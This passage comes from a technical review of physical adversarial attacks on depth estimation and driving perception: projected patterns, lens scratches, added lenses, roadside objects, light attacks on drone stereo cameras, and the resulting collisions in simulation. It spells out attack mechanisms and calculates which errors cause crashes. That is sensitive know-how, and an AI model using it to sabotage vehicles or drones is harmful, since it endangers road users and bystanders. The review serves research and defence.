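Patches and textures need a suitable surface, and many look out of place. In *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a new object to the scene instead. They identify the image regions that most influence the depth estimate and use an image-generating diffusion model to create an object that fits the surroundings.

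The gradient that increases the depth error usually points towards noise-like patterns that no real object has. To avoid these patterns, Chen and colleagues steer each update towards changes that the diffusion model can produce. They do this with a Jacobian-vector product, which gives the change in a network's output for a small change of its input in one direction. The generator needs no additional training. They report substantial depth shifts in digital and physical tests, and that their attack is more effective, more realistic and easier to use than earlier ones.

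An attack that adds an object to the scene also changes the scene's true depth. If a box is placed in front of a wall, a correct depth map should show a shorter distance at the box. Only errors relative to the true depth of the altered scene are due to the attack, so an ordinary object of the same size and position would be the right control.

### Projected light

An attacker can use a projector to change an object's appearance without touching it. The projector can only add light, so it cannot darken a surface or fully cover its colour. Its effect also depends on the surface's reflectance, the ambient light and the camera, all of which are difficult to simulate.

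Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, replaced the simulation with the real scene. Their system projects a candidate pattern, photographs the result, runs the depth model on the photo and scores the depth map. A search algorithm that needs only the model's output, not its gradients, then proposes new candidates near the best ones.

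All the physical experiments used a 1:12 scale indoor scene and aimed to make an object's predicted depth match that of the background. The main target was a convolutional network from 2016. A pattern optimised in simulation made half of a locker disappear from the simulated scene's depth map, but had a much weaker effect when the researchers projected it onto the physical scene. Optimising in the physical scene largely closed this gap. Half of a gas stove disappeared, and so did nearly all of a sofa, except for an armrest that the light did not reach. The armrest suggests that the error stayed close to the lit area, although the objective did not reward errors beyond that area.

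They also tested the small version of Depth Anything V2. Their presence score is 1 when an object keeps its original depth and 0 when it matches the background. The locker's score fell to 0.31, and most of its surface appeared to be at the same depth as the wall behind it, while its edges remained.

This search took 1,700 rounds of 32 candidates, or 54,400 projections. At one projection per second, it would last about 15 hours, and the scene and camera would have to stay unchanged throughout. Kusakabe and colleagues report no test with a moving camera, and they name the strength and visibility of the light as the main drawback. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in a current model from one view, but there is no evidence yet that the error lasts as a vehicle drives past.

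### A lens in front of the camera

A perturbation on the camera moves with it. In *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) placed an additional lens in front of a camera to change the apparent size of objects. A concave lens makes a car look smaller, so it should seem farther away, and a convex lens should have the opposite effect.

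Van Dijk and de Croon found that the networks they tested ignore apparent size, so it is unclear why this attack would work. The digital examples suggest a reason. Zhou and colleagues enlarged the whole image, or enlarged or shrank a circle around a car, and recorded Monodepth2's estimate. In the table, the third column gives the distance implied by size alone. The fourth gives the distance implied by the car's contact point with the road, if the circle is centred on the car and the camera is as high as the car's roof. Both columns assume that the published ratios refer to length rather than area.

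| Change | Original estimate | Expected from size | Expected from contact point | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image enlarged 1.25 times | 21.1 m | 16.9 m | 16.9 m | 16.4 m |
| Whole image enlarged 1.67 times | 21.1 m | 12.6 m | 12.6 m | 14.0 m |
| Circle enlarged 2 times | 24.7 m | 12.3 m | 16.4 m | 17.3 m |
| Circle enlarged 3 times | 24.7 m | 8.2 m | 12.3 m | 11.4 m |
| Circle shrunk to 0.8 | 14.0 m | 17.5 m | 15.5 m | 14.3 m |
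| Circle shrunk to 0.6 | 14.0 m | 23.3 m | 17.5 m | 14.8 m |

The contact point predicts the results for the circles better than size does, although neither explains why shrinking had so little effect. This is a rough calculation on a few examples, but it fits the earlier finding. A lens probably works more by moving the point where the car's wheels meet the road than by shrinking the car.

The physical tests placed a target vehicle 6, 9 or 12 metres from a phone or from cameras on the roof of a full-size car. Monodepth2 estimated the distances in metres. With a concave lens on the car's camera, the estimate for a vehicle at 9 metres rose from 8.6 to at most 10.9 metres, and at 12 metres from 11.7 to at most 13.1. At 6 metres, eight of the nine lens settings made the vehicle appear closer, the opposite of the intended effect. The phone showed larger shifts, up to 16.7 metres for a vehicle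 at 12 metres.

The study's main figures, 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex lenses, measure how far the estimated depth was from the depth that the lens formula predicts. A lower error means a more accurate attack, but a weak lens that changes almost nothing also has a low error. Without any lens, the estimates were already off by about 8%. One convex lens should have changed a vehicle's apparent depth from 12 to 10.5 metres, but the estimate was 14.9 metres.

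Blur is the main reason for these failures. The camera cannot focus on the area behind the lens and the rest of the image at the same time. With some convex lenses, a separate object detector no longer found the vehicle. The error covers everything behind the lens, which may be a circle or the entire image, and lasts as long as the lens stays in place. The researchers also simulated a crash in CARLA, but they edited the simulator's true depth map directly, so that run did not test how a depth network responds.

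### Scratches that act only in bright light

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied scratches on a camera's lens or protective cover. Unlike an added lens or a sticker, which alters every frame, a scratch has almost no effect most of the time. The scratch itself isn't visible in the image because the camera focuses on distant objects, but it scatters light from a headlight or bright reflection into a blurred streak near the source. If the source is on the car ahead, the streak follows that car from frame to frame.

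The attack, called SLASH, searches over four numbers that set the position and angle of two straight scratches. The same scratches must shift a vehicle's average estimated depth in the chosen direction over a sequence of 3 to 20 frames. The digital test rendered the streaks into 892 frames from 33 scenes of nuScenes, a driving dataset with laser-measured distances. It covered the depth models MonoDepth2, DCPI-Depth, and md4all, the last of which is designed for difficult conditions.

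The table gives the average change in the vehicle's estimated distance, as a percentage of its true distance. For the last two columns, the researchers grouped vehicles by distance and direction, then used some scenes to optimise the scratches and others to test them.

| Model | Light | Random scratches | Closer | Farther | Closer, unseen scenes | Farther, unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
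| MonoDepth2 | day | −3.0 | −20.3 | +14.3 | −13.0 | +6.1 |
| MonoDepth2 | night | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 | −25.1 | +2.9 |
| md4all | day | −1.1 | −15.7 | +11.5 | −3.6 | +5.3 |
| md4all | night | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 | −12.1 | +28.2 |
| DCPI-Depth | day | −0.6 | −9.3 | +5.0 | −6.1 | +3.2 |
| DCPI-Depth | night | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 | −6.3 | +22.2 |

The often-cited figures of 32% closer and 36% farther are the two largest entries, each from one model at night. Both measure the change caused by the attack, not the final error. At night, md4all overestimates distances by 14% without an attack, so the attack changes its estimate for a car at 20 metres from 22.8 to 16.3 metres. MonoDepth2 already underestimates distances by 11%, so its estimate for the same car falls to 11.9 metres, even though the attack shifts it less. DCPI-Depth's estimate rises from 20.6 to 27.8 metres.

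On unseen scenes, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of the effect they had on the scenes used for optimisation, with a median of about 62%. He et al. emphasise the best cases, at around 90%. Some of the weaker effects, such as that on md4all by day in the closer direction, are not much larger than those of random scratches. The figures apply only to vehicles at similar distances and directions to those used in the optimisation.

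The scratches transferred between models better than most perturbations described so far. At night, scratches optimised for md4all shifted MonoDepth2's estimates by −19.1%, and those optimised for DCPI-Depth shifted md4all's by −23.7%. The direction of the shift depended on the model under attack, whichever other depth model the scratches came from. MonoDepth2 and md4all estimated vehicles as closer, and DCPI-Depth estimated them as farther away. At night, random scratches shifted each model's estimates in the same direction as transferred ones did, so part of the error would arise from any scratch. An attacker without access to the target model could therefore expect to cause an error but couldn't choose its sign.

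The effect on 3D detectors was smaller. When the researchers optimised the scratches for each detector, the largest shifts were between 6% and 9%, all at night. Scratches optimised for a depth model hardly changed the distances the detectors estimated, but made them miss 13% to 52% of the vehicles they had previously found.

For the physical test, the researchers mounted two cameras, one above the other, with a scratched cover on one and a clean cover on the other for reference. A full-size SUV drove towards them. The researchers used the scratches optimised on nuScenes without adjusting them for the new site. The scratches worked best when the SUV was 15 to 30 metres away. In the strongest case, md4all placed it at about 26 metres instead of 20. With the SUV's lights off at night, the average change was only 0.1%, which is good evidence that the scratches needed the light to cause the shift.

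The test was full-size, but the cameras stood on a tripod and were not tested on the road. A car approaching at 10 metres per second crosses the effective range in 1.5 seconds. The effect also depended on the angle of the light, and at many angles it was close to normal variation. When headlights shone straight at the camera, glare hid the SUV altogether, and the detector missed it in every frame from the scratched camera but in only 6% of frames from the clean one. Streaks from many other lights can mask the intended one. The researchers haven't tested cameras behind a windscreen.

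Even with a stereo camera, a scratched cover over one lens made a surface 21 metres away appear about 2 metres away within the affected region. The vehicle textures that Zhao and colleagues optimised against stereo networks had to work across two consistent views. A scratch on one lens doesn't have this constraint because it changes only one image. The scratched-cover result comes from a single demonstration on a commercial camera, so it doesn't show how often such a false surface would appear.

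### Foundation depth models

Most of these results concern small networks trained for driving. The four studies by Cheng, Zheng, Zhou and He, each with colleagues, all attacked MonoDepth2, which dates from 2019. None of them included a foundation depth model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on millions of varied images. Kusakabe and colleagues attacked Depth Anything V2, but only its smallest version, on one object in a miniature room. The road-marking patches also changed the predictions of Depth Anything, but in edited images rather than on a real road. None of the full-size measurements above therefore applies directly to a current foundation model.

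## Effects on driving decisions

A wrong distance estimate is dangerous on the road only if it changes how the car moves. A modular driving system processes camera images through several programs in sequence. One estimates depth or 3D positions. Others detect objects, track them, predict their movement, plan a path and convert it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each program can reduce or worsen the errors it receives.

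### From a depth map to a brake command

A 3D detector draws a box around each object and gives it a confidence score. Each box summarises many pixels, so scattered errors largely cancel, but an error shared by all the pixels moves the whole box. A small drop in the score can also remove an object entirely, because later programs ignore boxes that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, a car is lost when its score falls from 0.31 to 0.29, even though a fall from 0.9 to 0.4 would not remove it. In the road test by Cheng and colleagues, a detector that used only the estimated depth found the patched car in just 5% of frames.

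The tracker links the boxes from successive frames. It starts a track after detecting an object in H consecutive frames and deletes the track after R consecutive frames without a detection. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested several pairs of H and R, including H = 3 and R = 5 from the open-source driving system Autoware.AI, and H = 4 and R = 40 from a research paper. If a detector misses an object in 70% of frames at random, the chance that it misses five given frames in a row is 17%. For 40 frames, the chance is below one in a million. Real misses tend to come in runs because successive frames look alike, so these chances are higher in practice and the tracker gives less protection.

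The two thresholds also make it quicker to create a false obstacle than to make a tracked one disappear. At 20 frames per second, a tracker with H = 4 and R = 40 accepts a false obstacle after 0.2 seconds but keeps a real one for 2 seconds after the last detection. An attack that only shifts an object's distance does not need to delete the track. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which combines each new position with a forecast from earlier frames. This reduces random errors but does not remove a constant error.

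A driving system predicts an object's future position from its estimated velocity, so a velocity error causes a position error that grows with time. If a changing depth error makes a parked car seem to drift sideways at 1 metre per second, a three-second forecast puts it 3 metres from its true position, almost a lane's width. A forecast that keeps vehicles in their mapped lanes would rule out some of these false movements.

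The planner then chooses between actions such as braking and continuing, and a small error can change the choice when the options are closely balanced. But the planner repeats the calculation many times per second, so correct input can reverse a bad choice while there is still room to react. The controller and the car's inertia smooth out very brief commands, but they cannot recover distance the car has already covered. If the car has lidar or radar, these sensors measure distance directly and can correct the camera's estimate.

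### When a wrong distance causes a collision

Suppose a car travels at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), reacts after a delay of t = 0.5 seconds and then brakes at a = 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

D = vt + v²/(2a) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 43.3 metres to stop if it covers 10 metres before the brakes act and then decelerates at 6 m/s². Suppose the system triggers braking when it estimates that a stationary obstacle is 43.3 metres away. If it overestimates the distance by 30%, the true distance is 43.3/1.3 = 33.3 metres. The car has 23.3 metres left when the brakes act, so it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 · 6 · 23.3), or about 11 m/s.

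More generally, if the estimate is k times the true distance, the impact speed is √(2aD(1 − 1/k)), as long as the brakes act before the impact.

| Overestimate | True distance when braking is triggered | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.3 m | 0 m/s |
| 10% | 39.4 m | 6.9 m/s |
| 30% | 33.3 m | 11.0 m/s |
| 60% | 27.1 m | 14.0 m/s |
| 100% | 21.7 m | 16.1 m/s |

The timing of the error matters as much as its size. If the 30% error disappears before the true distance falls to 43.3 metres, it does no harm. If it disappears at 38 metres, the car brakes at once and hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. The damage depends on the estimates during the half second the car takes to travel from 43.3 to 33.3 metres from the obstacle.

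Many attack tests measured errors at distances that matter only for slower cars. With the same delay and braking, a car needs 12 metres to stop from 34 km/h and 7 metres to stop from 24 km/h. The road markings described earlier were tested on obstacles 12 metres away, and the main digital test of Cheng and colleagues' patch used objects at 7 metres. The lens scratches studied by He and colleagues worked best at 15 to 30 metres. That range includes the stopping distance from 54 km/h (26 metres), but not from 36 km/h (13 metres) or 72 km/h.

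A planner can allow for such errors. Starting to brake at an estimated distance of 56.3 metres instead of 43.3 would prevent the collision despite the 30% error. Emergency braking at 9 m/s², if the road surface allows it, would also prevent the collision because the car would stop in 32.2 metres.

The example also assumes that the system treats the obstacle as stationary. If the tracker instead calculates speed from successive distance estimates, a constant 30% overestimate makes the car seem to approach at 26 m/s instead of 20. Distance and speed are then wrong by the same factor, so the time to collision is still correct and the error would not affect a planner that brakes according to it. A constant overestimate of 10 metres leaves the estimated speed correct but makes the time to collision too long.

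Underestimating the distance to an object causes early braking, which is usually safer than braking late. Early braking becomes dangerous when the system brakes hard for something that is not in the car's path and another vehicle is close behind.

### Ordinary objects beside the road

In *π-Jack* (2024), Zheng, Hu and colleagues attacked depth estimation using everyday objects with no special pattern, such as ladders, bins and clumps of grass, then tested the effect on detection and simulated driving. The attack relied on perspective cues, the lines and textures that indicate distance in a scene.

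To find these cues, the researchers measured how strongly each input pixel influenced MonoDepth2's depth estimate for a chosen target. The strongest influence came from the pavement and distant trees for a road sign, and from the road and a neighboring building for a car. If another object has lines or texture similar to the target's, the network can place both at about the same distance. In one example, a distant tree appears almost as close as a ladder. If an object hides the target's edges or base, the target may merge with something farther away. This fits the earlier evidence that networks estimate an object's distance from the point where it meets the ground.

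The attack searches over computer-rendered objects and their positions, using only the depth model's output. It maximises the average of

Σ_{i∈T} |f(x)ᵢ − f(xₒ)ᵢ|

where T is the target's region, x is the original image and xₒ is the image with the object added. The average covers five successive frames and five lighting conditions. Because the formula uses absolute differences, the attacker does not choose whether the target appears closer or farther away. For a driving system, that can decide between needless braking and braking too late.

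On 500 KITTI scenes, π-Jack changed the target's predicted depth by an average of 14.75 metres. The median change was 19.7 metres for trees, 11.2 for vehicles and 10.2 for traffic signs. The placed object did not have to touch the target in the image, and the predicted depth often changed elsewhere too. The patches on cars described earlier covered part of their target, so π-Jack gives better evidence that an error can spread from one object to another. Objects placed to mislead MonoDepth2 also misled DepthHints and ManyDepth, with depth changes only 2 and 3 metres smaller, respectively. The attack transferred much better than most optimised patches do, although the three networks are closely related.

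Zheng and colleagues also built 200 real scenes at test sites and on closed roads, where the average change was 10.14 metres. In tests with an Audi Q7's factory-fitted camera, the median change was about 20 metres when the object was 5 to 20 metres away, but it could fall to 3 metres when the object was 40 metres away.

As with other attacks that add an object, part of this change may be correct because the object can cover some of the target. Placing the same objects at random would show how much of the effect comes from the search.

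The detection test used MonoCon, a 3D detector that works from one image. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box, measured by intersection over union (IoU), met a set threshold. Average precision fell from 91% to 20% at a threshold of 0.5, and from 72% to zero at 0.7.

A detector that scores zero may still have found the cars but misplaced them. If two boxes 4 metres long differ only by a distance e along their length, their IoU is (4 − e)/(4 + e). An error of 0.8 metres is then too large for a threshold of 0.7, though a planner would still respond to a car misplaced by that much. Without an attack, average precision was surprisingly high, at 56% for a threshold of 0.9, where even an error of 22 centimetres counts as a miss. Few single-camera systems could locate cars that accurately in space, so the researchers may have measured the overlap in the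 image instead.

The researchers placed the objects in AWSIM, a simulator that runs the Autoware driving software. Without other traffic, the car made improper lane changes at a rate of 63.4% and braked abruptly at a rate of 55.0%. In 23.9% of cases, it left its course and hit something. With traffic, the likelihood of a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian was 42.4%. All these rates were zero without the attack. In one example, a ladder made a distant building seem to block the road, and the car braked so suddenly that the vehicle behind hit it.

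The incidents were less common when the object influenced the target for less than 100 milliseconds. A few frames of a false obstacle may therefore be enough to cause a reaction, which is consistent with the low threshold for starting a track.

The main weakness of the simulation is that Autoware used BEVDet, a multi-camera 3D detector, instead of the depth networks from the other tests. The collisions therefore don't show what a 10- or 15-metre error in those networks would cause. The paper also doesn't state the number of runs or give results for the same objects in ordinary positions. The simulation shows that roadside objects can disturb a complete driving system, but the collision rates are less reliable than their reported precision implies.

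### Attacks that fool the detector while the car still stops

Wang and colleagues asked whether attacks that succeed against a detector also cause traffic violations. Their study concerns missed stop signs, but a depth error has to pass through many of the same programs before it affects the car.

They tested three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, in five combinations with four object detectors. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found them in each distance range. In the SVL simulator, they then randomly removed detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car used a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard controllers. For each combination, it made ten runs at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 km/h).

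On average, the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of cases, but the car never crossed the stop line. The attacks worked mainly at long range, and the tracker had found the sign by the time the car needed to brake. For example, a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake, and the detector still recognised one of the attacked signs in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

The usual success rate also counts signs that the detector would have missed without an attack. The strongest attack hid the sign from YOLOv2, an older detector, in 71% of cases on average across the distance ranges. But YOLOv2 never detected an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. An unaltered sign would score 66% by the same calculation, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

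The researchers then developed an improved attack, SysAdv, with two changes. The first weights each sign size in the training images by how often it appears as a car approaches. Earlier attacks gave every pixel size s equal weight, but a car approaching at constant speed records many more frames in which the sign is small. Since s is inversely proportional to distance, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². The second change limits training to the critical range, from the farthest point at which the detector can detect the sign to the last point at which the car can stop.

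The table shows the effect of both changes. The original attacks caused no violations in these cases. Dashes mark speeds for which the paper gives no result.

| Attack and detector | Missed in critical range, original | Missed in critical range, SysAdv | Violations at 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 33% | 85% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 34% | 66% | 40% | 100% | – |
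| FTE on YOLOv5 | 27% | 57% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

With both changes, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. With only one, it was 20% or 28%, depending on the change. At 25 miles per hour, YOLOv5 still detected the sign in 96% of frames at 10 to 15 metres, which maintained the track. The 10% in the table required a further adjustment to the attack.

Earlier attacks can affect driving in some conditions. They had no effect in the stop-sign tests with the study's main settings, but with gentler braking, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 sometimes caused violations at 35 miles per hour. In a separate test, an earlier attack that hides pedestrians from the detector caused collisions in an average of 47% of runs, and SysAdv raised this to 82%.

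Removing detections at random may also make the car look safer than it is, because the tracker would lose the sign more often if real misses came one after another. The attacks required full access to the detector, and the researchers did not test a real autonomous car or a commercial driving system.

For depth attacks, the closest equivalent to this measurement would be the depth error at the braking point for each speed. Averaging the error over all distances could exaggerate or hide the danger, depending on where the errors occur.

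### Small errors that make a planner fail

Good detector scores might not guarantee safe driving. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the list of detected vehicles instead of the images. The attack could shift or rotate a vehicle's box, or delete it from individual frames.

The search first removed each vehicle completely from the detections to find one whose absence caused a collision. It then found the shortest gap in that vehicle's detection that still caused a collision. Finally, it restored detections at random and added small position and orientation errors, keeping a change only if the overall detection score improved and the collision still happened.

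One study used two planners in five scenarios in the CARLA simulator, including overtaking and turning at a junction. Before the attack, the system was adjusted until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collisions in any scenario. The attack's search still found failures in all five. In a left turn, the car crashed after a single missed detection among 390, with an average position error of 6 centimetres. The nuScenes detection score, which combines detection accuracy with errors in position, size and other properties, was 0.98 out of 1. In most of the failures, the score was higher than 99% of those that BEVFusion, a detector using cameras and lidar, achieved on real recordings.

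These failures needed precise timing. The errors occurred mainly when the car was close to the vehicle it would hit, and some repeatedly shifted that vehicle's apparent position, misleading the tracker. When Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to the errors, most collisions soon disappeared, although the detection scores stayed high. They concluded that the failures are isolated, meaning most similar inputs are safe.

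Isolated failures may still be numerous. The 100 safe samples are limited evidence of safety, because even if 3% of typical errors caused a collision, a test of 100 samples would include no collisions about 5% of the time.

An attacker who alters an image is unlikely to produce such an exact sequence of errors. But a large error doesn't need to be precise. In the first stage of the search, hiding one important vehicle for long enough also caused a collision. Depth attacks that make a car appear tens of metres away resemble this simpler case.

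Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, searched for more realistic errors. They trained a model that takes the true scene and a map and imitates the mistakes of three camera-based 3D detectors. Unlike the error models used in earlier attacks on planners, it includes false objects and errors that affect groups of objects together. It can also make one object appear several times along the same viewing ray, a common result of uncertain depth.

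The attack searched only among errors that were plausible under the model, and tested them on a planner trained to imitate human drivers. When the errors imitated those of the detector BEVFormer, the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision rose from 3.36% to 6.20%, or to 4.47% under a stricter plausibility limit. The successful errors were generally no larger than the real mistakes of the one detector the researchers compared them with. They mostly caused sudden braking or acceleration, which a wrong estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead could also cause.

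In both studies, the other vehicles followed fixed paths and could not react. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann and colleagues compared each three-second plan with the recorded movements of nearby objects. No car carried out the plans, so later corrections could not prevent a collision. The 6.20% is therefore the share of plans that were dangerous, not an accident rate.

### Systems with several cameras

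Many current driving systems combine images from cameras around the car into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) representation, a grid of features that shows the surroundings from above. A detector then uses this grid to predict 3D boxes around objects. Overlapping views and earlier frames could help the detector correct an error in one image.

In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an object beside a car can prevent such a system from detecting the car. They started with a cylinder 2 metres tall and 60 centimetres wide, optimised its shape and texture so that one object would work across many scenes, and rendered it consistently into all camera views. They also tested a plain grey cylinder in the same positions, a control that π-Jack lacks. The table gives mean average precision for all object types in nuScenes recordings, and the fall in correctly detected vehicles compared with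 the grey cylinder.

| Detector | No added object | Grey cylinder | Optimised object | Fewer vehicles detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.160 | 52% |
| BEVDet4D | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.184 | 50% |
| BEVFormer | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.210 | 32% |

The cylinder did some harm, partly by blocking the view, but the optimised object did much more. BEVDet4D also uses earlier frames, yet it was hardly more robust than BEVDet. A detection counted as correct only if its IoU was at least 0.5, so some vehicles counted as lost may still have been detected, but in a shifted position. With a threshold of 0.3, the reduction for BEVFormer was 25%.

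The effect was strongest near the object. When Li and colleagues placed one object at random, 7 to 27 metres from the camera car, BEVDet detected only 13% fewer vehicles. With ten objects, it detected 74% fewer. In a small physical test, a real object shifted one car's predicted box and produced a false second car. The study did not include a planner, so it doesn't show whether the camera car would have braked or steered differently.

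*SABER* also makes π-Jack's simulation more plausible, because both studies found that a nearby object can disturb BEVDet. But the evidence is indirect, since the objects in *SABER* had optimised textures and those in π-Jack looked ordinary.

Using earlier frames does not necessarily protect a detector from an adversarial object that stays in place. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to make an inserted traffic cone undetectable to three BEV detectors, two of which combine cameras with lidar. Because past observations can preserve evidence of the object even after an attack alters the current one, their method recreates the cone in earlier camera frames and lidar sweeps, as seen from the sensor's position at each time.

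BEVFormer keeps a running memory, so the optimisation also accounts for how each earlier image changes that memory. Cui and colleagues report that this hid the cone better than ignoring those changes, even when the history contained the same altered images. Averaging over time can thus reduce the effect of a brief error while preserving one that appears in every frame. The experiments inserted the cone into recordings and measured whether the detectors found it, not how a car would respond.

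### The gap between research and production cars

None of these driving results comes from a production car. π-Jack's road tests used an Audi's camera, but the depth networks were research models and the driving took place in simulation. The collisions caused by Zhao and colleagues' stereo texture were also simulated. Autoware and Apollo are complete driving systems, but they may differ from commercial ones in their sensors, trackers and safety margins. The stop-sign study showed that gentler braking alone can turn a safe stop into a violation.

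End-to-end driving models, which learn to plan directly from sensor data, require different tests. Sadeghi and colleagues excluded these models because their own method has to change a list of detected objects before it reaches the planner. End-to-end models pass information through learned features instead, and Hanselmann and colleagues suggest extending their error model to imitate errors in those features. An attack on the images would not need this extension, but researchers would have to judge it by the car's path because the model may not output distances to check.

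## Effects on drones, robots and augmented reality

The effect of a depth error depends largely on what the machine uses depth for. An error of 2 centimetres makes no difference to a car, but it can stop a robot's gripper from closing around a can. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of attacks on machines that act in the physical world, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that perception errors spread to later stages and grow. In the driving tests, some errors did grow, but others disappeared before the car had to react.

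### Drones and false obstacles

Lidar and radar are heavy and expensive for a small drone, so most high-end models use stereo cameras to detect obstacles. When an obstacle comes too close, the avoidance software overrides the pilot. Anyone who can create a false obstacle therefore has some control over the drone's movement.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, did this with two bright lights pointed at the drone's cameras, without access to its images or software. Each light looks brightest to the camera it points at, so the matching algorithm can mistake the two lights for a single object. Suppose the lights are a distance s apart and z metres away, and the cameras have a baseline B. The mismatch adds the spacing of the lights to the baseline, so the disparity becomes f(B + s)/z instead of fB/z, and the stereo formula gives a false depth of

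Z = Bz / (B + s)

With a baseline of 12 centimetres and lights 1 metre apart, the false obstacle appears at about a ninth of the lights' true distance, so lights 4 metres away produce a false obstacle at 43 centimetres.

The attack also uses lens flare. Strong light reflects inside a lens and leaves a faint green spot on the opposite side of the image. The algorithm can match the spots in the two images. Flare can occur even when the lights are outside the picture. At night the attack worked from up to 45° to the side, although the drone's cameras see only 30° to each side.

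The main target was a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, which reacts to obstacles closer than 6 metres. At night, the lights could create a false obstacle within this range from up to 13 metres away. From 14 or 15 metres, they produced only false depths above 10 metres, too far to trigger a reaction. In daylight, the maximum distance for the attack was 7 or 8 metres, depending on the test. Zhou and colleagues report that most of the measured depths matched their model, but in their table the predicted depth lies within the measured range in only 13 of the 28 cases where a false depth appeared. An attacker therefore could not reliably choose how far away the false obstacle would appear.

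In the flight tests, the drone braked and hovered while the pilot was still pushing it forward. In one daytime flight, with the lights 7 metres away, the drone reported an obstacle half a metre away. In a mode that steers around obstacles, it drifted off course, and moving the false obstacle from side to side made the drone shake. These flights were demonstrations, so they show that the drone can react this way but not how often it would.

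The conditions also favoured the attacker. The drone flew at 1 metre per second, 2 to 3 metres above the ground. The attack worked in rain, snow and a wind of 32 km/h, but Zhou and colleagues report that it can fail if the drone flies fast or high, or if ambient light exceeds 4,000 lux. Direct sunlight is many times brighter than that, so the daytime results apply to dull days.

A drone can usually hover safely in front of a false obstacle. Drifting is riskier, because the drone may move towards something its cameras do not cover. Hiding a real obstacle would be worse, and in some of the distance measurements the lights did make a near surface appear far away. Zhou and colleagues say an attacker might try to make a drone hit a tree, but their flights produced only braking, drifting and shaking.

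The attack also produced a false obstacle on an Intel RealSense camera, which projects an infrared pattern to help measure depth. Zhou and colleagues describe this as bypassing sensor fusion, but the test is a weak one because the same bright light can overwhelm both the stereo images and the infrared pattern. They acknowledge that the attack may fail if a system also uses lidar.

Errors in optical flow can move a drone out of position. Many drones hold their position by tracking the ground's apparent motion through a downward-facing camera. If an error makes the drone appear to drift left, the controller flies it to the right. According to Zhou and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues (2016) used this weakness to control a drone continuously from up to 3 metres away.

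### How a false depth enters a robot's map

A ground robot commonly divides the floor into cells and stores the probability p that each one contains an obstacle. The software combines measurements using the log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)). A depth reading that ends in a cell raises that cell's L, and one that passes through a cell lowers it, because the camera evidently saw past that point.

An overestimated depth can therefore keep a new obstacle off the map and also erase one already there. The false reading passes through the obstacle's cell and counts as evidence that the cell is empty. Suppose each hit adds 0.85 to L, each pass subtracts 0.4, and the software caps L at 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 97%. Nine false readings would then reduce L from the cap to −0.1 and the probability to 48%. At ten readings per second, an attack could erase a well-established obstacle in about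 a second.

A false obstacle appears even faster. One reading raises an unknown cell from 50% to 70%, and three correct readings bring it back below 50%. But if the robot turns away first, the false obstacle stays on the map. It can also block more space than it occupies, because planners keep the centre of the robot at least the robot's radius away from every obstacle. In a corridor 1 metre wide, a single false point in the middle leaves 50 centimetres on each side, too little for a robot 60 centimetres wide.

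Rescaling the whole scene can be equally disruptive. With a camera 50 centimetres above the floor, a uniform 20% underestimate of depth puts the floor 40 centimetres below the camera. The floor appears 10 centimetres too high at every distance, and software that treats anything above 5 centimetres as an obstacle would find no free space. A 20% overestimate would make the floor look like a drop. Software that fits a plane to the floor before looking for obstacles would avoid this problem. These examples are calculations, and real mapping software differs in how quickly it discards old readings.

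### Choosing where to grip

Many robot arms choose a grasp by generating possible gripper positions from a depth image, scoring each one and moving to the best. A gripper that opens to 85 millimetres has only 9.5 millimetres to spare on each side of a can 66 millimetres wide. If the camera looks straight down from 60 centimetres and the can is off-centre, on the viewing ray (0.5, 0, 1), a depth error of 2 centimetres moves the can's estimated position 1 centimetre sideways, so a finger hits it. The same error also makes the fingers close 2 centimetres too high or too low. Because the error is about 3% of the distance, every pixel would still count as correct under threshold accuracy.

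An attacker can also target networks that predict grasp quality from an image. *AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack by Alharthi and Brandão (2024) that lowered the predicted quality by changing the intensity of a single pixel or adding a barely visible sphere to the scene. A lower score doesn't necessarily make the robot drop the object. In one example from *AdvGrasp*, a grasp with a high score failed and one with a low score succeeded.

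### A robot that reaches for the wrong object

Some robots use a visuomotor policy, a network that takes a camera image and directly outputs the arm's next movement, with no separate stage for depth or grasp selection. The network still has to estimate distance somehow, but it doesn't produce a depth map that an engineer could inspect.

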